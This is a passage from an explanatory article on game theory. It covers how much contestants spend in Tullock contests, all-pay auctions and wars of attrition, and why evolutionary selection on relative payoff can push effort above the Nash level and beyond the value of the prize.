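# Overspending in evolutionary contests and wars of attrition

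## What is a contest, and how is its waste measured?

A contest is a competition for a prize in which effort raises the chance of winning and no competitor, win or lose, gets that effort back. In an ordinary auction, by contrast, only the winner pays. Economists study contests between lobbyists, litigants, firms and armies, and biologists study contests between animals for food, territory or mates. Both compare the contestants' total spending with the value of the prize. Contestants who correctly calculate their own best interest spend, on average, no more than the prize is worth. When strategies spread by doing better than rival strategies, spending can be higher and in some cases exceeds the prize's value.

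In a simple contest, two lobbyists want the same licence, worth 100 to whichever gets it. Each pays for meetings, reports and dinners before the official decides, and neither gets a refund. Effort means whatever a contestant spends on winning (money, energy, time or risk), measured in the same units as the prize. If one lobbyist spends 60 and the other 20, their chances of winning depend on the rule that determines the winner from their efforts.

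### Three payoff rules

In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, more effort improves the odds but settles nothing. With n contestants who spend x₁ to xₙ on a prize of value V, contestant i wins with probability

pᵢ = xᵢ^r / (x₁^r + … + xₙ^r)

and expects a payoff of pᵢV − xᵢ. If nobody spends anything, all have the same chance. The exponent r is the contest's decisiveness. At r = 1 the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of effort buys one ticket, so the lobbyist who spends 60 against 20 wins with probability 75%. At r = 2 the probability rises to 90%, and at r = 0 effort makes no difference at all. The rule suits cases in which the judge has other things to weigh, or cannot compare the efforts exactly, which is how Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, explain why the highest bidder for a political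 favour may still lose. Election advertising fits it well, and so do lawsuits, where the better-funded side can lose.

In an all-pay auction, luck plays no part in who wins. The highest bidder always gets the prize, and everyone pays their own bid. With two contestants, the higher bidder gets V minus its bid, the lower bidder loses its bid, and a tie splits the prize's expected value. This is the limit of the Tullock contest as r goes to infinity. It resembles a competition in which a jury can rank the entries exactly, or a race to be first with a product when second place is worth nothing.

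In a war of attrition, the last contestant to give up wins, and costs build up for all until the loser quits. With two contestants, both therefore spend the amount at which the loser gave up, and the winner never has to spend the rest of what it was prepared to spend. Strikes have this form, as do stand-offs between animals that display at each other until one walks away, and price wars in a market with room for one firm. In *War and Conflict in Economics*, Kimbrough, Laughren and Sheremeta place the war of attrition alongside the all-pay auction among economists' models of conflict.

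The same two lobbyists fare quite differently under these rules:

| Rule (V = 100; one lobbyist will spend up to 60, the other up to 20) | Expected payoff, larger effort | Expected payoff, smaller effort | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tullock contest, r = 1 | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| Tullock contest, r = 2 | 30 | −10 | 80 |
| All-pay auction | 40 | −20 | 80 |
| War of attrition | 80 | −20 | 40 |

### How much rational contestants spend

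In the raffle-like contest, two people who thought about their efforts would not stay at 60 and 20 for long. If the rival kept spending 20, the bigger spender could raise its expected payoff from 15 to roughly 30 by cutting its effort from 60 to about 25. These efforts are therefore not a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no contestant can raise its own payoff by changing only its own strategy.

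Tullock's contest has a simple one. Let each of the n − 1 rivals spend y while one contestant spends x. Its chance of winning is x^r / (x^r + (n−1)y^r), and a small extra unit of effort raises that chance by

r(n−1) x^(r−1) y^r / (x^r + (n−1)y^r)²

per unit. The contestant should go on spending until this gain, multiplied by V, has fallen to 1, the price of a unit of effort. The contestants are alike, so look for an equilibrium in which all spend the same and set y = x. The expression shrinks to r(n−1)/(n²x), and solving r(n−1)V/(n²x) = 1 gives

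effort per contestant = (n−1)rV/n², total effort = (n−1)rV/n.

Each contestant wins with probability 1/n, so its expected payoff is V/n minus its effort, or V(n − r(n−1))/n². This is negative when r exceeds n/(n−1), and a contestant facing a loss would do better to spend nothing. The formula therefore holds only for r up to n/(n−1), which is 2 for two contestants and about 1.11 for ten. Leininger (2019) notes in *Is it really Overdissipation?* that, within this range, the formula gives the only equilibrium in which contestants choose a fixed effort rather than randomise.

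For a prize of 100 and r = 1 the numbers are these:

| Contestants | Effort of each | Total effort | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Each extra rival makes the others spend a little less, but total spending still rises. It approaches 100 as the number of rivals grows but never reaches it.

### Are prizes fully competed away?

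The dissipation rate is the total effort of all contestants divided by the value of the prize. In the table, it is 50%, 75% and 90%. The word "dissipation" comes from research on "rent-seeking". Economists call a prize such as a licence or a protected monopoly a rent, and they say that contestants dissipate it when they use up resources to get it. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, trace the field to observations that Tullock published in 1967.

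Early writers mostly took the rate to be 100%. The best-known statement is in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, which the legal scholar Richard Posner circulated as a working paper (Posner 1974) and published as an article in 1975. Textbooks had counted only one social cost of monopoly, the loss from customers whom the high price drives away. Posner added the cost of becoming the monopolist. If obtaining a monopoly is itself a competitive activity, its expected profit should be zero, so firms should together spend as much as the monopoly is worth.

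Posner estimated the social cost of regulation in American air travel, where studies suggested that it had raised fares by about 66%. Assuming a straight-line demand curve, he put the total cost at 20% of the industry's revenue. Two thirds of that was the assumed spending on winning and keeping the monopoly, which nobody had observed and which Posner inferred from the size of the prize.

In *Efficient Rent Seeking* (a 1980 chapter, reprinted in 2008), Tullock objected that full dissipation is "not necessarily true", because average and marginal cost can differ. Posner's firms spend until the last dollar adds one dollar of expected value, the same condition that gives the Nash solution above. But Posner also assumed that the cost of winning a monopoly is constant, so each earlier dollar adds no more than the last. In Tullock's two-lobbyist contest, the earlier units add more. Each lobbyist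 stops at 25, where the last unit of effort adds one unit of expected value, but the 25 units together give an even chance of winning 100, which is worth 50. If two airlines had competed on those terms, the spending in Posner's estimate would halve and the total cost would fall from 20% of revenue to about 13%.

Dissipation approaches 100% as the number of contestants grows. With ten contestants, each unit of effort returns an average of 1.11 units of expected prize, and with a thousand, barely more than one. Free entry also raises dissipation. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón lets people choose between joining a contest and doing productive work, and they join until the two pay the same. If productive work pays 1 and the prize is 100, ten people join and their effort uses up 90% of the prize. Posner's assumption of full dissipation is therefore reasonable for a crowded field with easy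 entry, but much too high for two or three established rivals.

### Spending more than the prize is worth

Overdissipation is a dissipation rate above 100%. It is ex ante if the total effort expected before anyone moves exceeds the prize, and ex post if total effort exceeds the prize only in some chance outcomes.

Overdissipation ex ante cannot occur in a Nash equilibrium. A contestant who spends nothing cannot have a negative payoff, so in equilibrium every contestant's expected payoff is at least zero. Because somebody always receives the prize, these expected payoffs add up to V minus expected total effort. That sum cannot be negative, so expected total effort cannot exceed V. Baye and colleagues prove this for two contestants and every positive value of r, and they point out that the result does not depend on Tullock's particular formula.

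The two-contestant formula does not give an equilibrium when r = 3. Each contestant would spend 75, for a dissipation rate of 150%, and would expect to lose 25. Millner and Pratt mistakenly used 150% as the rational benchmark in a 1989 laboratory experiment and found that their subjects spent only 84% of the prize. Baye and colleagues calculated the true equilibrium for the bids available in that experiment and put the expected rate between 97.5% and 100%. The subjects still spent somewhat less than that, but most of the original gap came from the wrong benchmark.

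When a contest is that decisive, no fixed effort is stable, so contestants have to choose their effort at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. The simplest example is an all-pay auction with two bidders and a prize worth 100. If a rival's bid is predictable, the best response is to top it by a cent or to bid nothing, and either response gives the rival a reason to change its bid. In equilibrium, each contestant draws its bid at random, with every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely. A bid of 40 then wins 40% of the time, so its expected winnings equal its cost. The same is true of every other bid in that range, so none is better than another. The average bid is 50, so expected total effort is exactly 100, which is full dissipation. But the two bids add up to more than 100 half of the time, and both bidders may pay 90. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1999), in *The incidence of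 overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, found that spending in very decisive Tullock contests can also exceed the prize in particular outcomes, but never in expectation.

Uncertainty about the number of rivals can also cause overspending. A lobbyist who does not know how many others are competing chooses an effort that is sensible on average, so when unusually many turn up, their combined effort can exceed what the licence is worth.

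The ceiling on expected spending assumes that contestants can stay out without losing anything and that they judge their chances correctly. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024) models players who overestimate their probability of winning. Overconfidence lowers the efforts of both players when there are two who are otherwise equal, but with more than two it can raise effort above the Nash level and even push total effort above the value of the prize. The ceiling also assumes that contestants care only about their own payoff, which is not always true under natural selection.

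### When effort is waste

The dissipation rate measures spending, which is not always waste. Posner drew a comparison with theft. When a thief takes a radio, the radio still exists, so society loses nothing from the transfer itself. It loses the time and equipment that go into stealing, and into locks and guards. Lobbying for a licence is similarly wasteful if the lobbyists' work is of no use to anyone else. A cash bribe is slightly different, because the official can still spend the money.

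Spending in other contests can produce something of value. Research for a patent can lead to a useful invention, and a city's bid for the Olympic Games may improve the Games. Corchón concludes that a planner who cares about social welfare would stop a fight over monopoly rights but might subsidise a research contest. A rate above 100% therefore does not prove a social loss. Firms that together spend 120 on a patent worth 100 to its owner have overspent from their own point of view, but if the invention is worth 500 to the public, the race was still worthwhile for society.

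A contest may also award the prize to whoever can use it best, because contestants who value it more tend to spend more and win more often. Corchón recounts an argument of this kind about medieval Spain, where the crown favoured La Mesta, a syndicate of migrant shepherds, over farmers in disputes about pasture. Some historians link this policy to Spain's decline. But the shepherds paid the crown large quantities of gold. If willingness to pay reflected productive value, this suggests that the pasture was worth more to them than to the farmers. The inference is loose, because a well-organised group can outspend a more productive but scattered one.

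### Stability without calculation

The usual account of Nash equilibrium assumes people who know the rules and work out their best move. Animals do not do this, and neither do firms that just keep the habits that have served them well. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed a different test for biology. A strategy is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if no rare alternative can displace it once everyone uses it. Write E(S,T) for the payoff of strategy S against strategy T. S is an ESS if, for every alternative T, either E(S,S) is greater than E(T,S), or the two are equal and E(S,T) is greater than E(T,T). In words, a newcomer must do worse than the established strategy when facing the established strategy, or do equally well there but worse when facing other newcomers.

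Either way, the newcomer cannot do better against S than S itself does, which is the condition for S to be a Nash equilibrium when everyone plays it. Every ESS in this sense is therefore a Nash equilibrium, though some Nash equilibria are not ESSs. The definition assumes a very large population, as Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018) emphasise in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*.

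An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is sure to be a Nash equilibrium only if the population is large, though each contest can be small. Suppose a million animals meet in random pairs to compete for a prize of 100 under Tullock's rule with r = 1, and all spend the Nash effort of 25, earning 25 on average. A mutant that spends 30 wins slightly more often but earns only about 24.5 after subtracting its effort, so it dies out. It also reduces its opponent's expected payoff from 25 to about 20.5, but that loss has a negligible effect on the average among a million animals. In a small population the effect can be significant, which is why the mathematical economist Mark Schaffer's finite-population version of the ESS, under which no single deviant may earn more than those who keep to the strategy, need not be a Nash equilibrium.

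## Why does selection in a small population push effort above the Nash level?

Suppose that the two animals in such a contest are the whole population. If one raises its effort from 25 to 30, its own payoff falls from 25 to about 24.5, and its rival's falls to about 20.5. The payoffs would be the same in a population of a million, but here the rival is the only other animal, so the deviant earns about four units more than the rest of the population. If the animal that does better leaves more offspring, the effort of 30 will spread, even though it lowered the deviant's own payoff.

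### Schaffer's condition

*Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended Maynard Smith and Price's concept of evolutionary stability to populations of any size. Schaffer tests a strategy against a single deviant, because one contestant is the smallest possible group of deviants.

Suppose everyone uses strategy x except one deviant, which uses y. A(y,x) is the deviant's payoff, and B(y,x) is the payoff of each contestant who kept to x. The deviant succeeds if A(y,x) is greater than B(y,x), and x is a finite-population ESS if no y achieves this. The deviant's payoff before it switched, A(x,x), doesn't enter this comparison, whereas x is a Nash equilibrium if no y makes A(y,x) greater than A(x,x).

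The deviant also faces n − 1 contestants who all use x, whereas each of them faces n − 2 users of x and the deviant. A contestant who spends more therefore makes the contest harder for everyone except itself. This effect is strongest when the whole population meets in a single contest, and weaker in a larger population, where some members never meet the deviant.

Schaffer's condition amounts to maximising relative payoff, which is a contestant's payoff minus the average payoff of the others in its population. The contestants who play x all earn B(y,x), so a deviant who plays y has a relative payoff of A(y,x) − B(y,x). This difference is zero when y = x, so x is stable exactly when no y makes it positive, which means that x maximises a contestant's relative payoff when the others play x. A population at a finite-population ESS therefore behaves like players in a Nash equilibrium who care only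 about their relative payoffs.

Relative payoffs always add up to zero, because one contestant's lead is the others' deficit. If all contestants spend less, they can all earn more, but this doesn't benefit contestants who care only about being ahead.

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, give an extreme example with two players and two actions. If both choose A, each earns 4, and if both choose B, each earns nothing. If they choose differently, the A player earns 1 and the B player earns 2. A always gives a player the higher absolute payoff, since it earns 4 instead of 2 against A and 1 instead of 0 against B. Yet only B is stable when selection acts on relative payoff, so selection leads the pair from the best possible outcome to the worst. A player who switches to B when both play A drops from 4 to 2, but the rival drops further,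 from 4 to 1. If both play B and one switches back to A, that player's payoff rises from 0 to 1, but the rival's rises to 2.

### The stable effort in a Tullock contest

The steps that gave the Nash effort also give the stable effort, with relative payoff in place of absolute payoff. Let n − 1 contestants spend x while the deviant spends y. The deviant wins with probability y^r / (y^r + (n−1)x^r), and each of the others wins with probability x^r / (y^r + (n−1)x^r). The deviant's relative payoff is therefore

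D(y) = V(y^r − x^r) / (y^r + (n−1)x^r) − y + x.

A small extra unit of effort changes it by

D′(y) = nrV y^(r−1) x^r / (y^r + (n−1)x^r)² − 1

per unit. If x is stable, D has its peak at y = x, so this slope must be zero there. Setting y = x reduces the slope to rV/(nx) − 1, and solving for x gives

stable effort per contestant = rV/n, total effort = rV.

The central result of *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003) is that the evolutionarily stable effort is n/(n−1) times the Nash effort, where n is the number of contestants. It is therefore twice as high with two contestants, a third higher with four and a ninth higher with ten. Adding a contestant raises total effort in Nash equilibrium but leaves it unchanged at the ESS. The dissipation rate at the ESS is r, so total effort is less than the prize if r is below 1, equals it if r is 1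 and exceeds it, even ex ante, if r is above 1.

At r = 1, the contest is a raffle in which every unit of effort has the same expected value, V divided by total effort. If total effort is below the prize, V, each unit returns more than one unit on average, so whoever spends most earns most. If the total is above V, each unit returns less than one, so whoever spends least loses least. The total must therefore equal V for neither the bigger nor the smaller spender to have an advantage.

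For other values of r, the factor n/(n−1) comes from the harm to rivals. When all contestants spend x, each small unit of extra effort raises a contestant's chance of winning by r(n−1)/(n²x) and lowers each rival's chance by r/(n²x). A self-interested contestant counts only its own gain. Relative payoff also includes the average rival's loss, for a total of r/(nx), which is n/(n−1) times the contestant's own gain.

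Leininger explains the same factor by how much winning changes a contestant's relative payoff. A winner gets V more than the others, while a loser falls V/(n−1) behind the others' average, because one of them has the prize. The difference between winning and losing is therefore nV/(n−1), and the stable effort is what self-interested contestants would spend on a prize of that size. Leininger calls the debate about overdissipation "somewhat contrived", arguing that in nature the losers supply whatever the winner gets, so the true value of the prize is nV/(n−1), and spending never exceeds that. This is a fair point about contests in which the losers do supply the prize. But when the prize comes from outside, four contestants who together spend 120 on something worth 100 are, as a group, 20 worse off than if nobody had offered it.

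A slope of zero doesn't prove that rV/n beats every alternative. Sano (2006), in *Imitative learning in Tullock contests*, works through the remaining cases. For r up to 1, D has a single peak, so the zero slope is enough. If r is above 1, the first units of effort add almost nothing to the chance of winning, and D falls before it climbs to its peak at rV/n. The only other deviation that might do as well is zero effort. A contestant who quits earns 0, while each of the others earns V/(n−1) − rV/n. Quitting gives no relative advantage as long as the others' payoff is at least zero, which holds for r up to n/(n−1).

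The Nash formula has the same limit, but for a different reason. Beyond it, self-interested contestants would do better to quit. At the ESS, quitting is already more profitable once r exceeds 1, but the quitter still earns less than those who stay until r reaches the limit, where their payoffs are equal.

The limit also caps how far the formula can take the dissipation rate: 200% with two contestants, 133% with four and 111% with ten. In the most extreme case, two contestants with r = 2 each spend 100 on a prize of 100, and each expects to lose 50. With four contestants and a prize of 100, the two solutions compare as follows:

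| r | Nash effort of each (total) | Nash payoff of each | Stable effort of each (total) | Stable payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.4 (37.5) | 15.6 | 12.5 (50) | 12.5 |
| 1 | 18.75 (75) | 6.25 | 25 (100) | 0 |
| 1.2 | 22.5 (90) | 2.5 | 30 (120) | −5 |
| 1.33 | 25 (100) | 0 | 33.3 (133.3) | −8.3 |

Leininger (2003), in *On evolutionarily stable behavior in contests*, shows that the finite-population ESS differs from the Nash equilibrium in contests more generally, not just under Tullock's formula.

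At r = 1 the stable effort has a further property, which Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, call being unbeatable on average. So far the other contestants have all kept to the same strategy. Suppose instead that they spend whatever they like, a on average, while one contestant spends V/n. That contestant's relative payoff is then

(n−1)(V/n − a)² / (V/n + (n−1)a),

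which is never negative. With four contestants and a prize of 100, someone who always spends 25 finishes about 12 units ahead of the others' average if they spend 10 each, and about 5 ahead if they spend 40 each. A single rival may still do better, but the group's average cannot. So a contestant who wants to stay out of last place doesn't have to guess what the others will do.

### How selection can hold a population at a loss

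In the table's row for r = 1.2, the Nash effort is 22.5. At that effort, each of the four contestants has a one-in-four chance of winning 100 and expects to earn 2.5. If one of them raises its effort to 30, its expected payoff falls to 2.0, but each rival's falls further, to 0.2, which leaves it well ahead of them.

Selection favors even very small increases above the Nash effort. At that effort, the last unit a contestant spends adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings, so spending slightly more barely changes its own payoff. The same unit takes a third of a unit from each of its three rivals, which puts the spender ahead of them. As the common effort rises, an extra unit adds less to the spender's winnings. When everyone spends 30, it adds only 0.75, so the spender loses 0.25. Each rival also loses 0.25, so spending more no longer gives a contestant an advantage over the others.

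Each contestant now spends 30 for an expected return of 25, so it expects to lose 5. A self-interested contestant would avoid this loss by staying out. The table shows what happens to a contestant who changes its effort while the other three stay at 30.

| Effort of one contestant | Its expected payoff | Expected payoff of each of the others | Its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (no change) | −5 | −5 | 0 |
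| 40 | −8.0 | −7.3 | −0.7 |
| 22.5 (the Nash effort) | −3.4 | −3.0 | −0.4 |
| 0 (quits) | 0 | 3.3 | −3.3 |

The quitter gains 5 units by giving up, going from a loss of 5 to zero. But the three who remain now win one time in three instead of one in four, so each goes from losing 5 to earning 3.3, a gain of 8.3. Quitting therefore helps each of the others more than it helps the quitter, which is now the lowest earner. If the quitter then dies or goes out of business, and a copy of one of the others takes its place, the population is back to four contestants who each spend 30 and lose 5.

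The four would do much better if they all cut their effort together. At 10 each, they would have the same chances as before and would each expect to earn 15. But a contestant who then spent 11 would come out ahead of the other three, and its strategy would spread. Selection of this kind depends only on how the contestants' earnings compare with each other, so it can favor higher effort even when all four end up earning less.

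### Spite without ill will

Biologists call behaviour spiteful when it harms the one who does it and harms someone else more. The extra effort is spiteful in this sense, because the contestant who went from 22.5 to 30 lowered its own payoff by about 0.5 and each rival's by about 2.3. The Nash effort of 22.5 also hurts rivals, but a contestant would choose it for its own benefit alone, so only the extra 7.5 is spiteful. In general the spiteful part is rV/n², which is 1/n of the stable effort, or half with two contestants, a quarter with four and a tenth with ten. This agrees with Schaffer's more general finding that spite is strongest in the smallest populations.

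"Spiteful" here describes how effort affects payoffs, whatever the motive. Gu and colleagues treat the players as "representatives of behaviours" and note that what they know makes no difference. For example, suppose four family firms compete for the same public contracts, each with a customary budget for preparing bids. The managers follow custom and don't know what their rivals earn. Every few years the least profitable firm closes, and someone who trained at one of the others opens a new firm with the same habits. Budgets above the profit-maximising level will spread, even if every manager wishes the other firms well. Contestants who resented their rivals' success might spend just as much, and selection may favour that resentment, but the result doesn't depend on it.

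Economists have long used selection, rather than motives, to explain how firms behave. In 1950 Armen Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed dropping the assumption that firms maximise profit and instead treating the economic system as selecting among the things firms try. Milton Friedman then used natural selection to defend the assumption. He argued that firms that fail to maximise profit will not last, so economists may as well suppose that the survivors do maximise it. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that this argument can fail when firms are large enough to affect each other. A firm that gives up some profit reduces its own chance of survival, but if doing so reduces its competitors' chances by more, the firm is still more likely to survive than they are.

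### Would the losers not leave?

An expected loss of 5 in every contest seems unsustainable. An animal that always uses more energy than it gains will starve, a firm that always loses money will go bankrupt, and a sensible person will stop competing. This objection matters only if r is above 1, since at lower values the stable effort gives everyone an expected payoff of zero or more.

Sano objects to the idea that contestants spread a strategy by copying whoever did best. Even people who have little information and are bad at calculating know that they can avoid a loss by spending nothing. They are unlikely to copy someone who lost money merely because the others lost more. Sano therefore changes the rule so that contestants copy the best earner only if it at least broke even, and otherwise spend nothing. For every finite r above 1, long-run spending then settles either at V/n each, which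 is full dissipation, or at zero. Neither outcome is overdissipation, but the first can still exceed the Nash effort. In the example with r = 1.2, V/n is 25 and the Nash effort is 22.5.

Schaffer's condition gives the higher figure because it makes survival depend on relative payoff alone. It assumes that the number of contestants stays the same and that no loss is large enough to remove anyone. This makes sense if the contest is a small part of a contestant's life. An animal can fight over a mate with energy from food found elsewhere, and a firm can pay its lobbyists out of the profits of its ordinary business. The size of this other income doesn't affect the comparison if everyone has the same amount. If each of the four contestants has 20 from elsewhere, each ends up with 15 at the stable effort. A contestant who quits ends up with 20, which is more than before but less than the 23.3 that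 each of the other three ends up with.

Duffy and colleagues created these conditions in an experiment. Four people competed for a prize of 100 with r = 1, and each received a new budget of 100 every round, so nobody could go bankrupt. From time to time, a newcomer replaced whoever had earned least in the latest round. After the early stages, average spending was 25.00, the same as the stable effort. This is good evidence that people can reach that level when they must out-earn someone in their group to keep their place. But groups in which chance decided who left spent somewhat more, so the experiment doesn't show that selection raised effort.

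If contestants have no other income, the result depends on what it takes to survive. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, doubts that anyone would swap a profitable strategy for that of "the bankrupt mutant", and so considers only deviants that could survive. For firms choosing how much to produce, this means a deviant must at least break even. If the firms would produce at a loss under the ordinary ESS, output now stops rising once profits reach zero. The same test would stop the four contestants at 25 each.

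For all-pay auctions, Ireland sets a weaker test, under which a deviant must have some chance of not losing money. This rules out bids above the value of the prize, but it leaves the average loss unchanged and so does not prevent overdissipation. With two bidders and a prize of 100, both bid 100 every time. The winner breaks even and the other bidder loses 100, so each loses 50 on average.

A contestant who leaves for good, unlike one who stays and spends nothing, is no longer part of the comparison. If one of the four contestants leaves and is not replaced, the stable total is still 120. The remaining three then spend 40 each and expect to lose 6.7 each. If another leaves, the last two spend 60 each and expect to lose 10 each. As long as relative payoff decides which strategies survive, each departure increases the expected loss of those who stay, until only one contestant remains, with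 no rival to outspend.

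## How far does the result depend on population size, entry and the rules of the contest?

In the contests described so far, every member of the population takes part and uses up its effort whether or not it wins. Many contests differ on one of these points. A stag fights one rival out of the dozens in its valley, and a lobbyist may not know how many others are lobbying. Such differences change how much contestants overspend, and sometimes whether they overspend at all.

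### A larger population

Suppose that chance picks n contestants from a population of N. The deviant's opponents lose from its extra effort as before, but a member who keeps to the common strategy now meets the deviant in only a fraction (n−1)/(N−1) of its contests. A strategy is then stable if, when everyone else uses it, it maximises

own payoff − (n−1)/(N−1) × payoff of an opponent.

Leininger (2008), in *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests*, sets out this condition and gives Hehenkamp and colleagues' solution for Tullock contests:

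stable effort per contestant = (n−1)rV/n² × N/(N−1).

The first part is the Nash effort. The factor N/(N−1) arises because the contestants' chances of winning add up to one, so whatever a contestant gains in expected winnings by spending another unit, its opponents lose in total. Averaged over the N − 1 other members of the population, that loss is 1/(N−1) of the spender's gain. The extra spending therefore raises the spender's expected winnings relative to that average by N/(N−1) times the gain. The number of contestants who meet at a time doesn't affect the factor, because the opponents' total loss is the same however many of them share it.

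With a prize of 100 and contests between pairs, the Nash effort at r = 1 is 25, and the stable effort falls towards it quickly:

| Population (N) | Stable effort of each, r = 1 | Total per contest, r = 1 | Total per contest, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 75 | 150 |
| 11 | 27.5 | 55 | 110 |
| 101 | 25.25 | 50.5 | 101 |

Raising effort from 25 to 30 lowers a contestant's payoff by 0.45 and its opponent's by 4.5. In a population of two, this puts the contestant about four units ahead of the only other member. In a population of 11, the opponent's loss averages 0.45 across the ten other members, so the contestant gains no lead. In any larger population, the contestant falls behind the others' average.

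As the population grows, overdissipation fades even faster than the excess over the Nash effort. In contests between pairs, it occurs only if r is above 2(N−1)/N, which is 1 in a population of two, 1.33 in a population of three and 1.82 in a population of 11. The formula applies only up to r = 2, so in a large population only the most decisive contests lead to spending above the value of the prize. The excess is at most 1/(N−1) of that value.

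### Whom does the deviant have to beat?

Judging by these figures, overspending should hardly matter among hundreds of competitors. Ireland points out, however, that the N in the formula need not be the number of competitors. It depends on how much weight others, when judging whether the deviant's strategy succeeded, give to its direct opponents compared with people in other contests whom it never affected. If the direct opponents carry a weight w, then N = 1 + (n−1)/w. For pairs (n = 2), weights of 100%, 50%, 10% and 1% correspond to the four rows of the table.

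Suppose a firm has 2,000 sales staff who compete in pairs, each pair for a client worth 100 to the winner, at r = 1. If the firm ranks all 2,000 on what they earn after their own expenses and replaces the worst, the stable effort is almost exactly 25. If it replaces the worse of each pair, only the comparison with the direct opponent matters, and the stable effort is 50, even though the contests themselves are the same. Something similar happens without an employer when people can observe only a few others, because each of them is then in effect in a small population, however many competitors exist.

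Comparison with the past, by contrast, lowers stable effort. If people also remember how the original strategy did before anyone deviated from it, and give those results as much weight as the latest ones, a population of two behaves like a population of three, and stable effort falls from 50 to 37.5. The earlier results predate the harm that the deviant did to its opponent, so the deviant's advantage looks smaller when they are included.

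Ireland finds the same dependence among firms that choose how much to produce. In markets with two firms each, where a 1% rise in price reduces demand by 2%, the firms' margin in Nash equilibrium is 25% of the price. Selection reduces it to about 17% if the population consists of two such markets, and to zero if there is only one.

This flexibility makes the theory harder to test, because any effort between the Nash level and rV/n is stable for some weighting of the rivals. Observed spending therefore supports the theory only if independent evidence shows whom the contestants compare themselves with, and Ireland has no measurements of the weights that real firms or their managers use.

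### Uncertain and costly entry

Gu and colleagues model a contest in which each of n potential contestants takes part with probability p and chooses its effort without knowing how many others have entered. The stable effort is still n/(n−1) times the Nash effort. Uncertainty changes how much an extra unit of effort is worth, but any increase in one contestant's expected winnings still reduces the combined expected winnings of the other n − 1 by the same amount.

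Random participation does change how much effort each contestant makes. With five potential contestants, a prize of 100 and r = 1, the Nash effort is 16 and the stable effort 20 if all are certain to take part. If each takes part half the time, these rise to about 20 and 25. Contestants make the most effort when they expect one or two rivals, because effort is useless against none and achieves little against four. Expected total effort at the stable level still falls from 100 to about 63, because fewer contestants take part. Overdissipation is therefore less likely, since it requires high participation as well as r above 1. With five potential contestants and r = 1.25, the highest value the formula allows, each must take part more than about 65% of the time for overdissipation to occur.

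The picture changes when contestants decide for themselves whether to enter and must pay a fixed cost to do so. A strategy then consists of a probability of entering and an effort to make after entering. Gu and colleagues show that selection raises both. Their formulas give the following results for three potential contestants, a prize of 100 and r = 0.75, where total spending includes the entry costs:

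| Entry cost | Nash: chance that each enters | Nash: expected total spending | Stable: chance that each enters | Stable: expected total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 65 | 100% | 90 |
| 16.7 | 100% | 100 | 100% | 125 |
| 25 | 79% | 99 | 100% | 150 |
| 50 | 44% | 82 | 56% | 122 |
| 70 | 24% | 56 | 31% | 79 |

When the entry cost is 16.7, the Nash effort is also 16.7. Each of the three contestants spends 33.3 in total for a one-in-three chance of winning 100, and so breaks even on average. Selection raises effort to 25, which gives each contestant an expected loss of 8.3. A contestant who stayed out would avoid that loss but fall 8.3 behind the other two, because each of them would then have an even chance of winning and an expected gain of 8.3.

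This explains why total spending can exceed the prize even when r is below 1, which is impossible if entry costs nothing. At low values of r, extra effort soon adds little to the chance of winning, so contestants stop spending before they have used up the value of the prize. Here their stable effort adds up to 75, which leaves 25. Self-interested contestants would enter only as long as this surplus covered the cost of entry. Under selection, contestants continue to enter at a loss, because anyone who stays out leaves a larger share of the prize to the others.

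In this example, overdissipation occurs for entry costs between about 8.3 and 60.7. At the upper end, each contestant enters only 42% of the time, and about one time in five nobody claims the prize. Overdissipation occurs at every value of r that the model allows, for some range of entry costs. This result depends on counting the entry costs, because effort alone can exceed the prize only when r is above 1. The type of entry cost also matters, since travel and preparation use up resources, whereas a fee moves money from the contestants to the organiser.

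Santos-Pinto and Sekeris find that overconfidence also increases the number of entrants, but their contestants misjudge the odds. In Gu and colleagues' model, the same entry rate would be stable even if contestants knew the odds exactly.

In the long run, population size may depend on what members earn. Shunda (2010), in *Evolutionarily Stable Behavior in Winner-Pay Contests*, assumes that a population grows when its members earn more than they need to subsist and shrinks when they earn less. In a Tullock contest with r = 0.5 and a prize of 100, the contestants spend 50 in total and share the remaining 50. If each needs 5 to subsist, the population settles at ten. When r is above 1, no population can support itself from the contest alone.

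### Who pays, and how surely the larger effort wins

Shunda mainly studies a variant in which the losers pay nothing. A city that promises a new stadium in its Olympic bid, for example, may have to build it only if it wins. The chance of winning, p, still follows Tullock's rule, but a contestant who bids x now expects a payoff of p(V − x). The Nash bid is (n−1)rV/((n−1)r + n) and the stable bid is rV/(1 + r). With two contestants, a prize of 100 and r = 1, these are 33.3 and 50. Selection still raises bids above the Nash level, but never above the prize, however high r is.

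When only the winner pays, a bid above the prize's value V loses money whenever it wins. If V is 100 and everyone bids 110, a contestant who cuts its bid to 90 can no longer lose money, while the others still can, so it does better than they do. When losers pay too, a contestant who cuts its effort helps its opponents, because they spend the same effort as before but have a better chance of winning. Overdissipation therefore requires that losers pay, and selection on relative payoff isn't enough by itself.

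In the all-pay auction everyone pays and the highest bid wins for certain. Its Nash equilibrium is a random choice of bids, and so is its stable strategy. Leininger derives it in *Is it really Overdissipation?*. The probability that a bid is x or less is

F(x) = ((n−1)x/(nV))^(1/(n−1)), for x between 0 and nV/(n−1),

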